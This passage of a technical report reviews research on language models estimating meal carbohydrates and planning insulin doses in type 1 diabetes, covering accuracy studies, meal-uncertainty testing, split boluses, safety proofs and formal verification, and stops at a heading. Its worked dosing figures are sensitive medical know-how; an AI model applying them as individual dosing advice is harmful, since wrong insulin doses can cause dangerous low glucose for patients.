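The range of meals a program should test depends on how wrong the carbohydrate estimates are. *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*, a trial of a photo app called SNAQ, cites earlier studies in which people's errors ranged from 20.9% to 71.0%. In one of those studies, which used canteen meals, people with type 1 diabetes were wrong by an average of 71.0% and the app by 44.3%. For the 60 g lunch, an error of 44.3% is about 27 g, which corresponds to 2.7 U of insulin or a glucose change of 106 mg/dL.

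Language models estimate carbohydrates much better when someone has already weighed the food. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) gave four models written descriptions of 124 invented meals, such as 80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil. Three clinicians had agreed on the correct values using food composition tables. The average error was 2.7 g for ChatGPT-5.0, 4.8 g for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.5 g for DeepSeek R1 and 6.0 g for Claude 4 Sonnet.

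Averages across all meals don't show how the models performed on the meals that matter most for safety. Among meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, Claude's estimate was off by more than 10 g in 45.8% of cases, Gemini's and DeepSeek's in 29.2% each, and ChatGPT's in about 4%. Claude's average error on these meals was 18.5 g, equivalent to 1.85 U of insulin for the person in the example. Zagaroli and colleagues kept only one answer per meal, so their results don't show how much a model's answer changes when someone asks again.

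#### The same photo, 500 times

Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, published in April 2026, tested four models on 13 meal photos, submitting each photo to each model more than 500 times. It used a prompt adapted from an open-source AID app and the lowest randomness setting available. The table shows the gap between a model's highest and lowest carbohydrate estimates for one photo, converted into insulin at 1 unit per 10 g.

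| Model | Median variation | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 U | 13.6 U |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 U | 16.6 U |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 U | 16.2 U |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 U | 42.9 U |

The largest gap came from a photo of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 g of carbohydrate. A pump's maximum bolus limit would block the dose for 484 g but might not block one for 120 g.

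Five of the photos had good reference values from packets or weighed portions. On these, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have caused a dosing error of more than 2 U, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude. 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would have caused an error of more than 5 U.

Diabettech recommends asking the model three to five times and comparing the answers, which reveals some of the uncertainty but not an error that the model repeats. A cheese sandwich contained 40 g of carbohydrate according to the bread packet, and Claude answered about 28 g in all 510 queries. Comparing Claude with the two Gemini models would not have revealed the mistake either, because they also settled on about 28 g. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g.

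Claude's confidence scores had no correlation with its accuracy, and for the other three models, higher confidence was weakly correlated with lower accuracy. A program therefore shouldn't test a narrower range of meals because the model's confidence score is high.

#### Two photos of one meal

The photo itself is another source of variation. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, collected 20 pairs of photos, each pair showing one meal from two camera angles or with its dishes in two arrangements. They sent each photo to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 60 times, then split the variation into two parts:

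average squared difference = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

Here Y_A and Y_B are single answers for photos A and B, and μ_A and μ_B are the averages over repeated answers. The first term measures the effect of changing the photo, and the other two measure how much the answers vary for the same photo.

For example, suppose the answers average 50 g for one photo and 62 g for the other, with a standard deviation of 4 g for each. The average squared difference between an answer for one photo and an answer for the other is 144 + 16 + 16 = 176, so a typical difference is about 13 g. Averaging many answers per photo would remove the two 16s but leave the 12 g gap, so the person would need to take a second photo.

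GPT-5.1's answers varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o, mainly because changing the photo affected them more. A newer model is therefore not necessarily more consistent. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the answers with the true values, so they measured consistency but not accuracy.

More information about the meal helps. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o's average error fell from 18.1% with moderate context to 13.7% with full ingredient details. In the paper's own test of 150 food items, NutriDish, a purpose-built system, had an average error of 5.9 g, or 22.1%, and did better than ChatGPT-5.

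#### Food served and food eaten

Even a perfect estimate from a photo taken before a meal gives only the amount of food served, not the amount eaten. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) compared eight models on 802 meals for which researchers had weighed what people ate. A model shown only a photo taken before the meal could badly underestimate the energy served and still have a small average error for the energy eaten, because people left some of their food. The study's main measure was energy, but the same problem applies to carbohydrate.

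Suppose the plate holds 60 g of carbohydrate, the model estimates 45 g, and the person leaves a quarter of the meal. The estimate matches the amount eaten only by luck. If the person finishes the same meal another day and the model gives the same estimate, the insulin dose will be 1.5 U too small.

Adding a photo taken after the meal improved the models' estimates. That photo comes too late for a dose taken before eating, but a program could use it to set the second part of a split dose.

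### Testing the plan against other meals

A program can simulate the same plan with several versions of each meal. For the 60 g lunch, it might try 30, 60 and 90 g, each on time, 30 minutes late and an hour late, plus no lunch at all. That makes ten runs for one meal. Covering every combination of three such meals takes 1,000 runs. The meals can't just be tested separately, because a skipped breakfast can still affect the response to a late lunch.

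The errors above suggest that 50% and 150% of the stated amount are not extreme when that amount is a guess or comes from a photo. A narrower range would be enough for weighed food. The run with no meal should stay in both cases, because even weighed food may go uneaten.

No fixed dose can pass all these tests. Six units is right for 60 g of carbohydrate but dangerous with no food, so a program that accepted only doses that were safe in every run would reject every ordinary meal bolus. The plan therefore has to include a response for when the meal doesn't happen, and the program has to simulate that response too.

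In the example, the instruction might be to take 15 g of sugar if lunch hasn't started 30 minutes after the dose. In a simulation, glucose would still fall below 70 about an hour and three quarters after the dose, even if all 15 g reached the blood promptly. A complete instruction would cover the rest of the 50 g, pause background insulin, schedule further glucose checks and cancel any later correction calculated as if the person had eaten.

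The instruction needs a trigger that works in time. "If glucose falls below 70" comes too late, because the sensor lags and most of the insulin has yet to act. Asking "Have you started eating?" at a set time gives more warning. The program should also test what happens if the person doesn't reply. If the plan is safe only when the person notices a message during a meeting, a smaller first dose would be better.

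The safety check in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* is fairly close to this method. It pairs each of a dosing algorithm's top-ranked doses with every meal size on a list and forecasts glucose for each pair. But it treats the meal sizes as options to recommend. To handle uncertain meals, it would have to accept a dose only if forecasts that include the planned responses were safe for every likely meal size.

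### Taking the dose later or in parts

The person can keep a meal dose correctable by holding part of it back until they know what they are eating. This makes glucose higher after the meal, because insulin given later also takes effect later. The table shows the trade-off for the 6 U dose if the person learns 30 minutes after the planned start whether lunch is going ahead.

| How the person takes 6 U | Already taken if lunch is off | Fall it can cause (mg/dL) | Largest rise in glucose from waiting (mg/dL) |
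|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 6 U | 240 | 0 |
| Half at the start, half after 30 minutes | 3 U | 120 | 18 |
| Evenly over two hours | 1.5 U | 60 | 65 |
| All after 30 minutes | 0 U | 0 | 35 |

The last column compares each method with taking the full dose at the start. Splitting the dose halves the danger from a cancelled lunch but causes a fairly small rise in glucose. It suits a meal whose size is uncertain, because the second part can be reduced if the person has eaten less than expected.

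An extended bolus, such as the one over two hours, has an advantage with slow meals, although it looks like a poor choice in this table. If the 60 g reaches the blood over six hours, spreading the insulin over two hours keeps glucose between about 105 and 145 mg/dL, while taking the same 6 U at the start causes the fall to 64. A plan should therefore state whether a meal is likely to digest slowly, and the program should simulate both speeds if nobody knows.

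These options depend on the pump. Of the five pumps compared earlier, only two offer extended boluses. Li and colleagues list four that can cancel an ordinary bolus while it is running, but few people learn that they won't be eating in time to do so, since even the slow DASH finishes 6 U in four minutes.

On a closed-loop pump, a late dose can also cover some of the same food twice. If the person eats first, the controller adds insulin in response to the rise in glucose, and the full 6 U would then come on top of that insulin. The program should recalculate the second part of a split dose just before delivery, using the food eaten so far and the insulin the controller has already added.

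### Meal failures in SweetBench

Li and colleagues turned many of these problems into test cases. SweetBench, their set of 212 tasks for controllers in the DiabetSim simulator, includes eight scenarios about meal timing and leftover insulin. Each scenario has versions for several virtual patients, and together they make up 56 of the 212 tasks.

| Scenario | What happens | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A01 | The person eats several small snacks while a large, slow meal is digesting | 6 |
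| A02 | Two slow meals are still digesting when the person eats again | 8 |
| A03 | The person takes insulin for a meal, doesn't eat it and then exercises | 8 |
| A04 | The person takes insulin for breakfast, skips it and goes without food for a long time | 6 |
| B01 | Repeated doses follow a small meal, and the insulin outlasts the food | 6 |
| B02 | The person exercises and eats small meals while stacked doses are still acting | 8 |
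| B03 | An extended bolus keeps running after a cancelled meal, and replacement food comes late | 6 |
| B04 | The person treats a low with sugar, which is still entering the blood while the main meal is delayed | 8 |

B03 shows that an extended bolus protects against a cancelled meal only if someone stops it. B04 tests the opposite mistake, in which the controller gives a correction dose because rescue sugar has made glucose rise. That dose may cause another low before the main meal arrives.

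In their main test, Li and colleagues compared five language models with conventional controllers and told none of them about meals. Each had only sensor readings, the pump's state and records of its own actions, and had to infer a cancelled meal from falling glucose. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest argument for using a language model here, which is that a person can report the change of plan in one sentence. The researchers tested the effect of written reports, but in scenarios about a leaking pump and exercise.

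In one of their detailed cases, from the sensor-error group, the model (Claude Opus 5.5) had to detect the problem itself. A nine-year-old virtual patient received insulin for breakfast, missed the meal and then exercised, while her sensor read too high. On the first morning, the model requested a fingerstick, found that her blood sugar was low and gave 12 g of sugar. On the second, it remembered the sensor error, checked again and gave 15 g. On the third, before the expected fall in blood sugar, it cut background insulin to 20% for two hours.

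The patient still spent 3.5% of the three days below 70 mg/dL, though this was a clear improvement on the 11% under the OpenAPS algorithm. The scenario's schedule set the breakfast doses, so the case tests whether the model can rescue the patient, not whether it would have waited for the food before giving the insulin. Waiting would have been a better response by the third morning.

In another case, with overlapping slow meals, a language model limited to insulin pens and five injections a day kept a virtual patient's glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dL for 53% of the time. The figure was 61% with a pump and 71% with a pump and a background controller. Glucose did not fall below 70 mg/dL in any of these runs. The pens used a slower-acting insulin than the pump, and there was only one run of each kind, so the pump's flexibility may explain only part of the difference. The result still fits the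 arithmetic above, in which small adjustments over several hours suit a slow meal better than one large dose.

### Changing the meal instead of the dose

A plan can also reduce the risk by changing the food. In *From Prediction to Intervention*, Huang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that edits meals but not insulin. The agent uses a model of the individual person to predict their glucose for two hours after a meal.

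The agent first changes only the portions of the foods already in the meal. A fixed program rejects any version whose energy differs from the original by more than 10%. It also limits each food group's share of the energy and allows only realistic portion changes, such as steps of 10 g. The predictor scores the versions that pass, and the agent uses the scores to write new ones. The agent stops when the predicted rise in glucose, added up over two hours, is at least 10% smaller. If changing portions isn't enough, the agent may replace a few foods with others of the same type, such as one staple for another.

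The program also rejects any food it can't find in its nutrition databases. This rule makes sense for insulin plans too, because a language model can invent a food or its carbohydrate content, and the program can't check a food that isn't listed.

Huang and colleagues tested the agent on recorded meals from four datasets. For 12 people with type 1 diabetes, the average predicted rise was 13% smaller with the agent's meals than with the lunches and dinners they had chosen themselves, the smallest improvement of the four groups. When the researchers removed the cycle of scoring and rewriting, the language model's edits made the predicted rise for this group 24% larger than with the original meals.

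Nobody ate the edited meals, and the predictor that guided the edits also scored the results, so a meal that scored well only because of a prediction error would have counted as a success. The researchers found similar gains when they repeated the test with a different predictor, but that predictor also appears to have both guided and scored the edits.

The two-hour limit, which DIETS shares, is a more serious weakness for people who take insulin, because about half of a meal dose has yet to act by then. If the agent cuts the carbohydrate from 60 g to 50 g and the person still takes 6 U, the extra unit will lower their glucose by 40 mg/dL, and much of that drop will come after the prediction ends. The change would therefore improve the two-hour score. Huang and colleagues don't describe recalculating the dose for the edited meal. In an insulin plan, the program should finalize the meal first,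 then calculate the dose from it and simulate both.

### Managing without meal announcements

The danger of a cancelled meal would largely disappear if nobody had to take insulin in advance. The candidate algorithm mentioned earlier, MiniMed's Vivera, is designed to work without carbohydrate counting or manual meal doses. In its first trial, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used it for three consecutive three-week phases, Isaacs reports:

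| Phase | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Announcing every meal | 82.3% |
| Announcing no meals | 73.8% |
| Announcing meals when they chose | 76.7% |

Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% throughout, and there were no serious device-related adverse events. Without meal announcements, time in range was 8.5 percentage points lower, or about two hours less per day. Since time below 54 mg/dL barely changed, most of those two hours were probably spent above 180 mg/dL, as expected when insulin starts only after glucose has begun to rise.

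The participants already managed their diabetes well. They had spent about 83% of the time in range on the MiniMed 780G before the trial, so Vivera did no better than the older system when they announced every meal. The trial was small and short, and it didn't include people with higher average glucose. After the American Diabetes Association's 2026 meeting, MedTech Dive reported that a larger trial, intended to support approval, was about halfway to full enrolment.

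Current systems can partly make up for a missed mealtime bolus. Medtronic (2026) says that 780G users with the recommended settings averaged 76.3% time in range on days when they missed one. This is hard to compare with Vivera's 73.8%, because people who missed one bolus may have taken the others. Medtronic advises against skipping boluses on purpose.

A system like Vivera would remove the carbohydrate counts and meal boluses from a language model's plan. In the example day near the start of this report, the plan would no longer include boluses for breakfast, lunch and dinner. This would also remove the errors that come with them, including a misread photo, a wrong sign in the bolus formula and 6 U taken for a lunch that is never eaten.

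The plan would still contain the glucose target, any other device settings, preparation for exercise and sugar to treat low glucose. Vivera allows a target as low as 90 mg/dL, although most participants kept it at 100. Insulin delivered by the controller can also keep acting after the food has been absorbed. Someone who goes for a run an hour after lunch may have several units of active insulin that are not in the plan, so the program would have to read that amount from the pump before approving the exercise.

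Optional meal announcements bring back some of the uncertainty, because a person might announce lunch one day and not the next. A plan that adds a manual bolus after the controller has started responding to a meal could cover that meal twice. One reasonable rule would be to allow a meal bolus only when the food is in front of the person, and otherwise leave the meal to the controller.

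## What counts as a safety guarantee

A plan that passes a simulation was safe for one simulated patient, with one set of meals and one sequence of sensor errors. That result doesn't show whether the plan would still be safe if the patient ate a slightly larger lunch.

Researchers can estimate a plan's failure rate by running many simulations. If 300 randomly chosen runs contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. For someone who follows a new plan every day, a 1% rate would still mean three or four days a year when the plan fails. The estimate also applies only to the mix of patients and meals that the researchers sampled.

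A proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows, including those nobody has simulated. It requires stated limits on everything uncertain, such as how sensitive the person is to insulin and how fast a meal can raise their glucose, and it guarantees nothing outside those limits.

### A proof with one variable

Suppose a person's body pulls glucose back towards 110 mg/dL, closing 1% of the gap every minute. Exercise, stress and snacks push glucose up or down by an unknown amount d, which never exceeds 0.3 mg/dL per minute:

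dG/dt = −0.01(G − 110) + d, with d between −0.3 and 0.3

At 70 mg/dL, the body's pull is +0.4, so glucose rises by at least 0.1 mg/dL per minute whatever d is. At 180, the pull is −0.7, so glucose falls. Glucose that starts between 70 and 180 can therefore never leave that range, which mathematicians call forward invariant.

A barrier function turns this argument into a formula that a program can check. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the lower limit, a suitable one is h = G − 70. The condition is that, everywhere in the safe set and for every allowed disturbance,

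dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some positive constant α

The closer glucose gets to 70, the more slowly h may fall, and at 70 it may not fall at all. In this example, dh/dt is at least 0.1 − 0.01h, so the condition holds with α = 0.01. If exercise could make d as low as −0.5, glucose at 70 could keep falling, and the proof would fail.

### Why the safe set must include insulin on board

A range of glucose values isn't enough once a person has taken insulin. In the earlier example of three 1.5 U corrections, glucose was 139 mg/dL at 11 pm, but the 2.5 U still active was enough to lower it to about 40. A better barrier function subtracts the fall still to come, at 40 mg/dL per unit:

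h = G − 40 × IOB − 70

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | G − 70 | G − 40 × IOB − 70, after any dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pm | 220 | 150 | 90 |
| 9 pm | 209 | 139 | 30 |
| 10 pm | 180 | 110 | −30 |
| 11 pm | 139 | 69 | −30 |
| About 1:15 am | 70 | 0 | −30 |

The better function turns negative with the third dose, more than three hours before glucose falls to 70. From then on, only food or a cut in background insulin can prevent low glucose.

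This function stays constant between doses because each unit of insulin that acts lowers glucose by 40 and insulin on board by 1. Only a new dose reduces its value. A program that refuses any dose that would make the function negative therefore keeps the person in the safe set, provided that background insulin matches their needs and one unit never lowers their glucose by more than 40.

If the true sensitivity might be as high as 60, the program can use 60 in the formula, which would limit the 9 pm dose to about 1 U. After both doses, glucose would settle at about 70 if the sensitivity is 60 and about 120 if it is 40.

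### Plans "guaranteed" by a neural network

Banerjee and Gupta used a related method to count how many of their language models' plans were "guaranteed safe". The table compares those figures with the share that passed simulation.

| System | Passed simulation: ordinary / unusual | "Guaranteed": ordinary / unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 with verifier | 100% / 91.2% | 93.5% / 89.1% |
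| Fine-tuned Phi 2 with verifier | 90% / 69.6% | 84% / 65.8% |
| Llama 2 alone | 50% / 40.2% | 47% / 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 25% / 30.4% | 23% / 30.0% |
| GPT o4-mini alone | 20% / 14.7% | 19% / 14.4% |

Their method looks for a function V that acts like a distance from the glucose target. V must be zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always shrinking, so that dV/dt + λV is negative for some positive λ. For each plan, they run a simulator calibrated to the person and train a neural network to represent V along the simulated path. The network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is:

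(dV/dt + λV − 0.01)²

If the loss reaches zero in fewer than 300 rounds of training, they count the plan as guaranteed safe.

Zero loss makes dV/dt + λV equal to +0.01, but the stated condition requires it to be negative. V would therefore shrink only while it was above 0.01/λ.

More seriously, the printed loss has no term for low glucose. If V is the constant 0.01/λ, its rate of change is zero and the loss is zero for any plan, including a lethal one. Some plans failed the test, so either the software includes terms that the paper leaves out or training didn't find the constant solution.

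The guarantee also can't mean that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, because under the complete system's plans for unusual situations, glucose was below 70 for an average of 3% of the day. To prove that a plan meets the 4% rule, the model would need another variable that counts the minutes below 70, and the proof would have to show that the count stays under 57.6 minutes, which is 4% of a day.

Some of the percentages are also hard to interpret. For example, 93.5% of the 20 ordinary situations would be 18.7 plans. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they don't say so. They also write that safety guarantees "cannot be currently provided for LLMs". A check on the finished plan wouldn't need a guarantee about the model that wrote it, but this check doesn't guarantee that the plan is safe either.

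### What happens between the samples

Even with a correct loss, training checks the barrier condition only at a finite number of points. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) trains barrier functions on points sampled from the starting states, the unsafe states and the whole state space. These points cover much more than one simulated day, but the condition could still fail between them. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) therefore requires a separate verification step after training.

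The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) describes how to cover the gaps between test points by using a limit on how fast the tested quantity can change. Suppose the quantity must stay at or below zero and can change by at most 0.2 for each 1 mg/dL of glucose. If the test points are 1 mg/dL apart, every value between them is within 0.5 mg/dL of a test point, and the quantity can rise by at most 0.1 over that distance. A result of −0.1 or lower at every test point therefore proves that the condition holds between them.

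Checking a grid of points works well for glucose alone, where about 110 points cover the range from 70 to 180. But the number of points multiplies with each added variable. The UVA/Padova simulator that Banerjee and Gupta used has 13 variables, so even ten values for each would require 10 trillion points. A solver can instead search for a counterexample and return it to the training program, but according to the survey, most such methods work only on small networks.

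Newer methods can train a network so that zero loss proves it is a valid certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this by calculating the loss over whole regions instead of separate points. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar result for networks whose output moves in only one direction as each input rises. The highest and lowest outputs of such a network over a box are at two opposite corners, so a whole region is much easier to check.

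When a full proof isn't possible, a program can monitor the barrier function while the device runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this because its trained barrier "is not necessarily a valid certificate". For insulin, the function would have to include insulin on board, or the warning would come too late.

All of these methods still depend on the person's parameters. A proof for one set of values wouldn't apply after the person's insulin sensitivity changed, unless the proof allowed for a range of values.

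### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, allow for such a range. They designed an insulin controller and proved that it keeps glucose between two limits under stated conditions. Their model has three variables:

dG/dt = −S_G·G − X(G + G_b) + D

dX/dt = −P₂X + P₃I

dI/dt = −n(I + I_b) + u/V

G is glucose relative to the person's resting level, G_b. X is insulin's current effect on glucose, and I is insulin in the blood relative to its resting level, I_b. D is glucose arriving from food, u is the pump rate, and V is the volume the insulin spreads through. The other symbols are constants that vary between people.

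The controller works backwards through these equations. It uses the glucose reading to calculate how much insulin effect is needed, then how much insulin the blood should contain to produce that effect, and finally the pump rate. The proof shows that the errors in both insulin variables stay within bands that narrow over time. It also requires the body to clear insulin fast enough when the insulin level needs to fall, because, as Singh and colleagues write, "the pump cannot withdraw insulin".

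The theorem assumes that the person's constants lie within known ranges, that food never raises glucose faster than a known limit, and that errors in estimating the three variables are bounded. The three variables must also start inside their bands. If six further inequalities hold, glucose stays within its limits forever and the pump rate stays between zero and its maximum. As in the one-variable example, the proof shows that at each limit, even the worst allowed disturbance can't push the variable across.

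#### Are the conditions realistic?

Singh and colleagues don't publish the controller's gains, the widths of its bands or the limit on meals, so nobody can check the six inequalities directly. The numbers they do publish suggest the conditions are very strict.

At 70 mg/dL with the pump off, the virtual patient's body raises glucose by 0.28 mg/dL per minute. Leftover insulin lowers it by 70X mg/dL per minute, where X is the strength of the insulin effect, so X must be below 0.004 to keep glucose from falling. The effect fades by only 2.5% per minute, so below that limit X can shrink by at most 0.0001 each minute. The proof therefore requires the controller to change its demand for insulin effect by no more than 0.0001 each minute.

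To keep glucose below 180 mg/dL after the largest meal in the test, the controller must be able to command an effect of at least 0.0135. It raises the commanded effect from zero to the maximum as glucose rises from 125 to 180 mg/dL. With these figures, the conditions hold only if glucose in that range changes by no more than about 0.4 mg/dL per minute. Glucose commonly changes by 1 or 2 mg/dL per minute after a meal, so the test probably violated at least one of the conditions.

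The estimation error can also exceed its limit, which Singh and colleagues set at three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 1 in 370 will be larger than that, or nearly one a day with a reading every five minutes.

#### The 72-hour test

The simulated controller still kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 72 hours with ten unannounced meals of 25 to 70 g, and the pump never exceeded its limit of 144 mU per minute, or 8.6 U per hour. The result was the same for a second virtual patient with three times the insulin sensitivity. Glucose also stayed in range in 300 three-day runs that varied the patient's body, the meals or both.

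A conventional linear model predictive controller with no safety proof also kept both patients in range for the full 72 hours, so a perfect simulation record can't show that a theorem is responsible for the result.

When Singh and colleagues tested their controller on a 13-variable simulator, average time in range over a day with three meals fell to 93.4%. Glucose never went below 70, but it was above 180 for the remaining 6.6% of the time, which the theorem would have ruled out. They state that the proof doesn't extend to this simulator. Their three-variable model also puts insulin straight into the blood and leaves out the sensor's delay, and both simplifications make control easier.

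#### Could it certify a language model's plan?

The theorem applies to a controller that sets all the insulin delivery, so it has no term for a dose that a person or language model adds. A pump that delivers a 6 U lunch bolus at 1.5 U per minute runs at ten times the theorem's maximum rate. The proof does cover unannounced meals within a limit, so a plan that changed only the food could meet its assumptions.

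A program could cover added doses by estimating the three variables after each proposed dose and rejecting any dose that would take one of them outside its band. The certified controller would then always take over from a state that the proof covers. Singh and colleagues didn't test this. Such a program might reject most ordinary boluses because the bands must be so narrow.

### Safety limits that held only in training

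Learned controllers can come with a weaker assurance. In safe reinforcement learning, a program improves its decisions by trial and error while keeping the average penalty for unsafe outcomes below a limit. Individual runs can still exceed that limit, and the assurance covers only the patients used in training.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested whether controllers trained this way stay safe for new patients. In each of nine patient groups, covering three age groups and three treatment types, the researchers trained each of eight algorithms on one virtual patient, then tested it for seven simulated days on patients not used in its training. The controllers recommended boluses and meals, while background insulin stayed fixed.

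The goals were more than 80% time in range and a score below 5 on a risk index that penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both goals on average. On new patients, none of those seven met either goal. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%. The eighth algorithm achieved less than 40% time in range even on the training patients.

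Training on a single patient per group is a severe test, and a developer could use more patients. But a controller that meets its safety limits for one patient can fail to meet them for another.

#### What run-time filtering restored

The researchers then added a filter, or "shield", that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead and makes the controller less likely to choose options with dangerous forecasts. For type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained 3 to 8 percentage points of time in range, and the other two lost slightly. The largest gain was 14 points, for type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 2 without a pump, time in range improved for every algorithm, but glucose became more variable for three of them.

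A simpler filter with fixed rules often made control worse. Its corrections for high glucose caused low glucose, so it recommended food, which raised glucose again. Rules that each look sensible can therefore create a harmful cycle together.

The forecasting filter also has a theorem, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose that, with 99% probability, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high. If the filter allows only doses whose forecast stays above 80 mg/dL, glucose stays above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with at least 99% probability. Over 20 decisions, though, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 20%.

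The filter the researchers tested is looser than the one in the theorem. It makes risky doses less likely without forbidding them, and it turns off its forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because the forecasts made it overreact in that range. The researchers also warn that unannounced meals and acute stress can make the forecasts wrong. The improvements are good evidence that filtering helps in simulation, but they don't guarantee that each dose is safe.

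### Turning written rules into logic

Before a program can prove that a plan follows a rule, the rule has to be in a formal language. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses a language model to translate written constraints into logical formulas, which a human expert reviews. A language model then writes a plan, and a conventional solver checks it against the formulas. If the plan fails, the model receives the faulty step and the rule it broke, and tries again.

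Xu and colleagues tested this on 50 block-stacking problems and 50 route-planning problems. Explaining the fault produced more successful plans than just reporting that the plan was invalid. Xu and colleagues guarantee that any plan the system outputs satisfies the formulas, but not that the system will find one.

SafePilot works with a finite number of separate states, such as which block is on top of which, so it can't predict glucose. It would suit rules about commands, such as "take no correction within two hours of the last bolus" or "check the infusion site before a second correction".

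The main risk is that the formula doesn't match the rule. In one of SafePilot's examples, a driver must visit cities C and D before going to G. The formula also rejects a driver who skips all three cities, which the rule allows. The mistake is harmless there because every driver has to reach G. A more serious mismatch is that Banerjee and Gupta's formula for the 4% rule allows no time below 70.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) measured how often language models make such mistakes. Six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translated 15 software requirements five times each. The share of correct translations ranged from 63% to 83%. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the requirement was violated.

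They found that models often reversed an "if". A similar error is easy to make with insulin. Take the rule "corrections are allowed except when glucose is falling fast":

wrong: if glucose is not falling fast, a correction is allowed

right: if the plan gives a correction, glucose is not falling fast

The wrong version of the specification does not restrict what happens while glucose is falling fast. A plan that gives a correction dose of insulin during the fall would pass, and the solver's proof would be valid.

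#### Finding ambiguous rules

Safety requirements are sometimes ambiguous as originally written. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They had a language model translate each requirement into a formula five times and used a solver to check whether the five formulas were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not. For a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, for example, the formulas differed on whether exactly 33 and exactly 40 were allowed. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements to remove the ambiguity, all the translations agreed.

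The same test could expose the ambiguity in "no correction within two hours of the last bolus", which doesn't specify whether the two hours run from the start or the end of an extended bolus. The solver would return a case where a correction is allowed under one reading but not the other, and a clinician could judge that case without reading any logic.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake five times. Hall and Eiers also translated the formulas back into English and then into logic again. All 64 haemodialysis requirements passed this check, as did 135 of 144 for a pain-relief pump, and the other nine passed after one repair. This check can also miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. A safer test is to write several short plans, have a clinician judge each one acceptable or unacceptable, and then confirm that the formula sorts them correctly.

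### Why a conditional proof is still useful

All these proofs depend on assumptions that can fail in real life. If a patient goes for an unplanned run, for example, the guarantee may no longer hold, so a critic could fairly question how useful it is.

A proof still shortens the list of possible causes of failure. Suppose a program applies the barrier function with insulin on board, and the person's glucose still goes below 70 mg/dL. Then one unit of insulin lowered their glucose more than assumed, background insulin exceeded their needs, exercise lowered their glucose, or the program had the wrong glucose reading or record of doses. A language model's sign error isn't on the list, because the program would have tested the dose whatever its source.

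Engineers can work on a safety proof's assumptions one at a time. For instance, the proofs for GlucOS assume that the sensor's error is at most 10%, which a fingerstick can help to check. If a reading violates this assumption, the proof no longer applies, and the program can stop automatic corrections before the user's glucose is low.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, similarly argues for putting certified filters between the model and the equipment. It also favours using the model as a supervisor, so that the controller underneath keeps its guarantees. For insulin, that works only if the supervisor's doses and setting changes stay within the range the controller's proof covers. The survey notes that researchers have barely analysed how errors in a model's targets and constraints, or its switches between operating modes, affect the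 systems below it.

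## The language model as adviser, supervisor or controller

How much the checks have to catch depends on the language model's role. An adviser's mistake reaches the pump only if a person enters it. A supervisor can send a bad dose straight to the pump, but the conventional controller it supervises can start compensating within minutes. When the language model is itself the controller, only the checks can stop a bad dose from reaching the patient.

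| Role | Decisions a day | What the checks need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A few | Ask about recent insulin and food before any advice |
| Supervisor | 24 to 30 | Test each dose, and each command that overrides the controller |
| Controller | Up to 288 | Test every dose, with a fallback always ready |

The figure for a supervisor assumes one decision an hour, plus a few for alarms. A controller that responds to every sensor reading makes 288 decisions a day.

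### Advice that a person has to enter

A language model is most useful as an adviser when there is time to catch its mistakes. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) supports using language models to explain glucose patterns and help people prepare for appointments, but not to adjust doses. If the model misreads last week's data, a clinician has time to notice before anyone changes a setting.

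Advice about an immediate dose leaves no such time. Healey and colleagues found that chatbots often recommended a correction dose without an adequate warning about insulin on board, and called for patient-facing systems to verify recent insulin first. Pump users are also protected by the pump's own dose calculator, which has a record of recent boluses. The adviser can help with the inputs, such as the carbohydrate in a meal, and leave the dose to the calculator. Someone who overrides the calculator with a chatbot's number loses that protection.

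### Direct control in LLM-T1D

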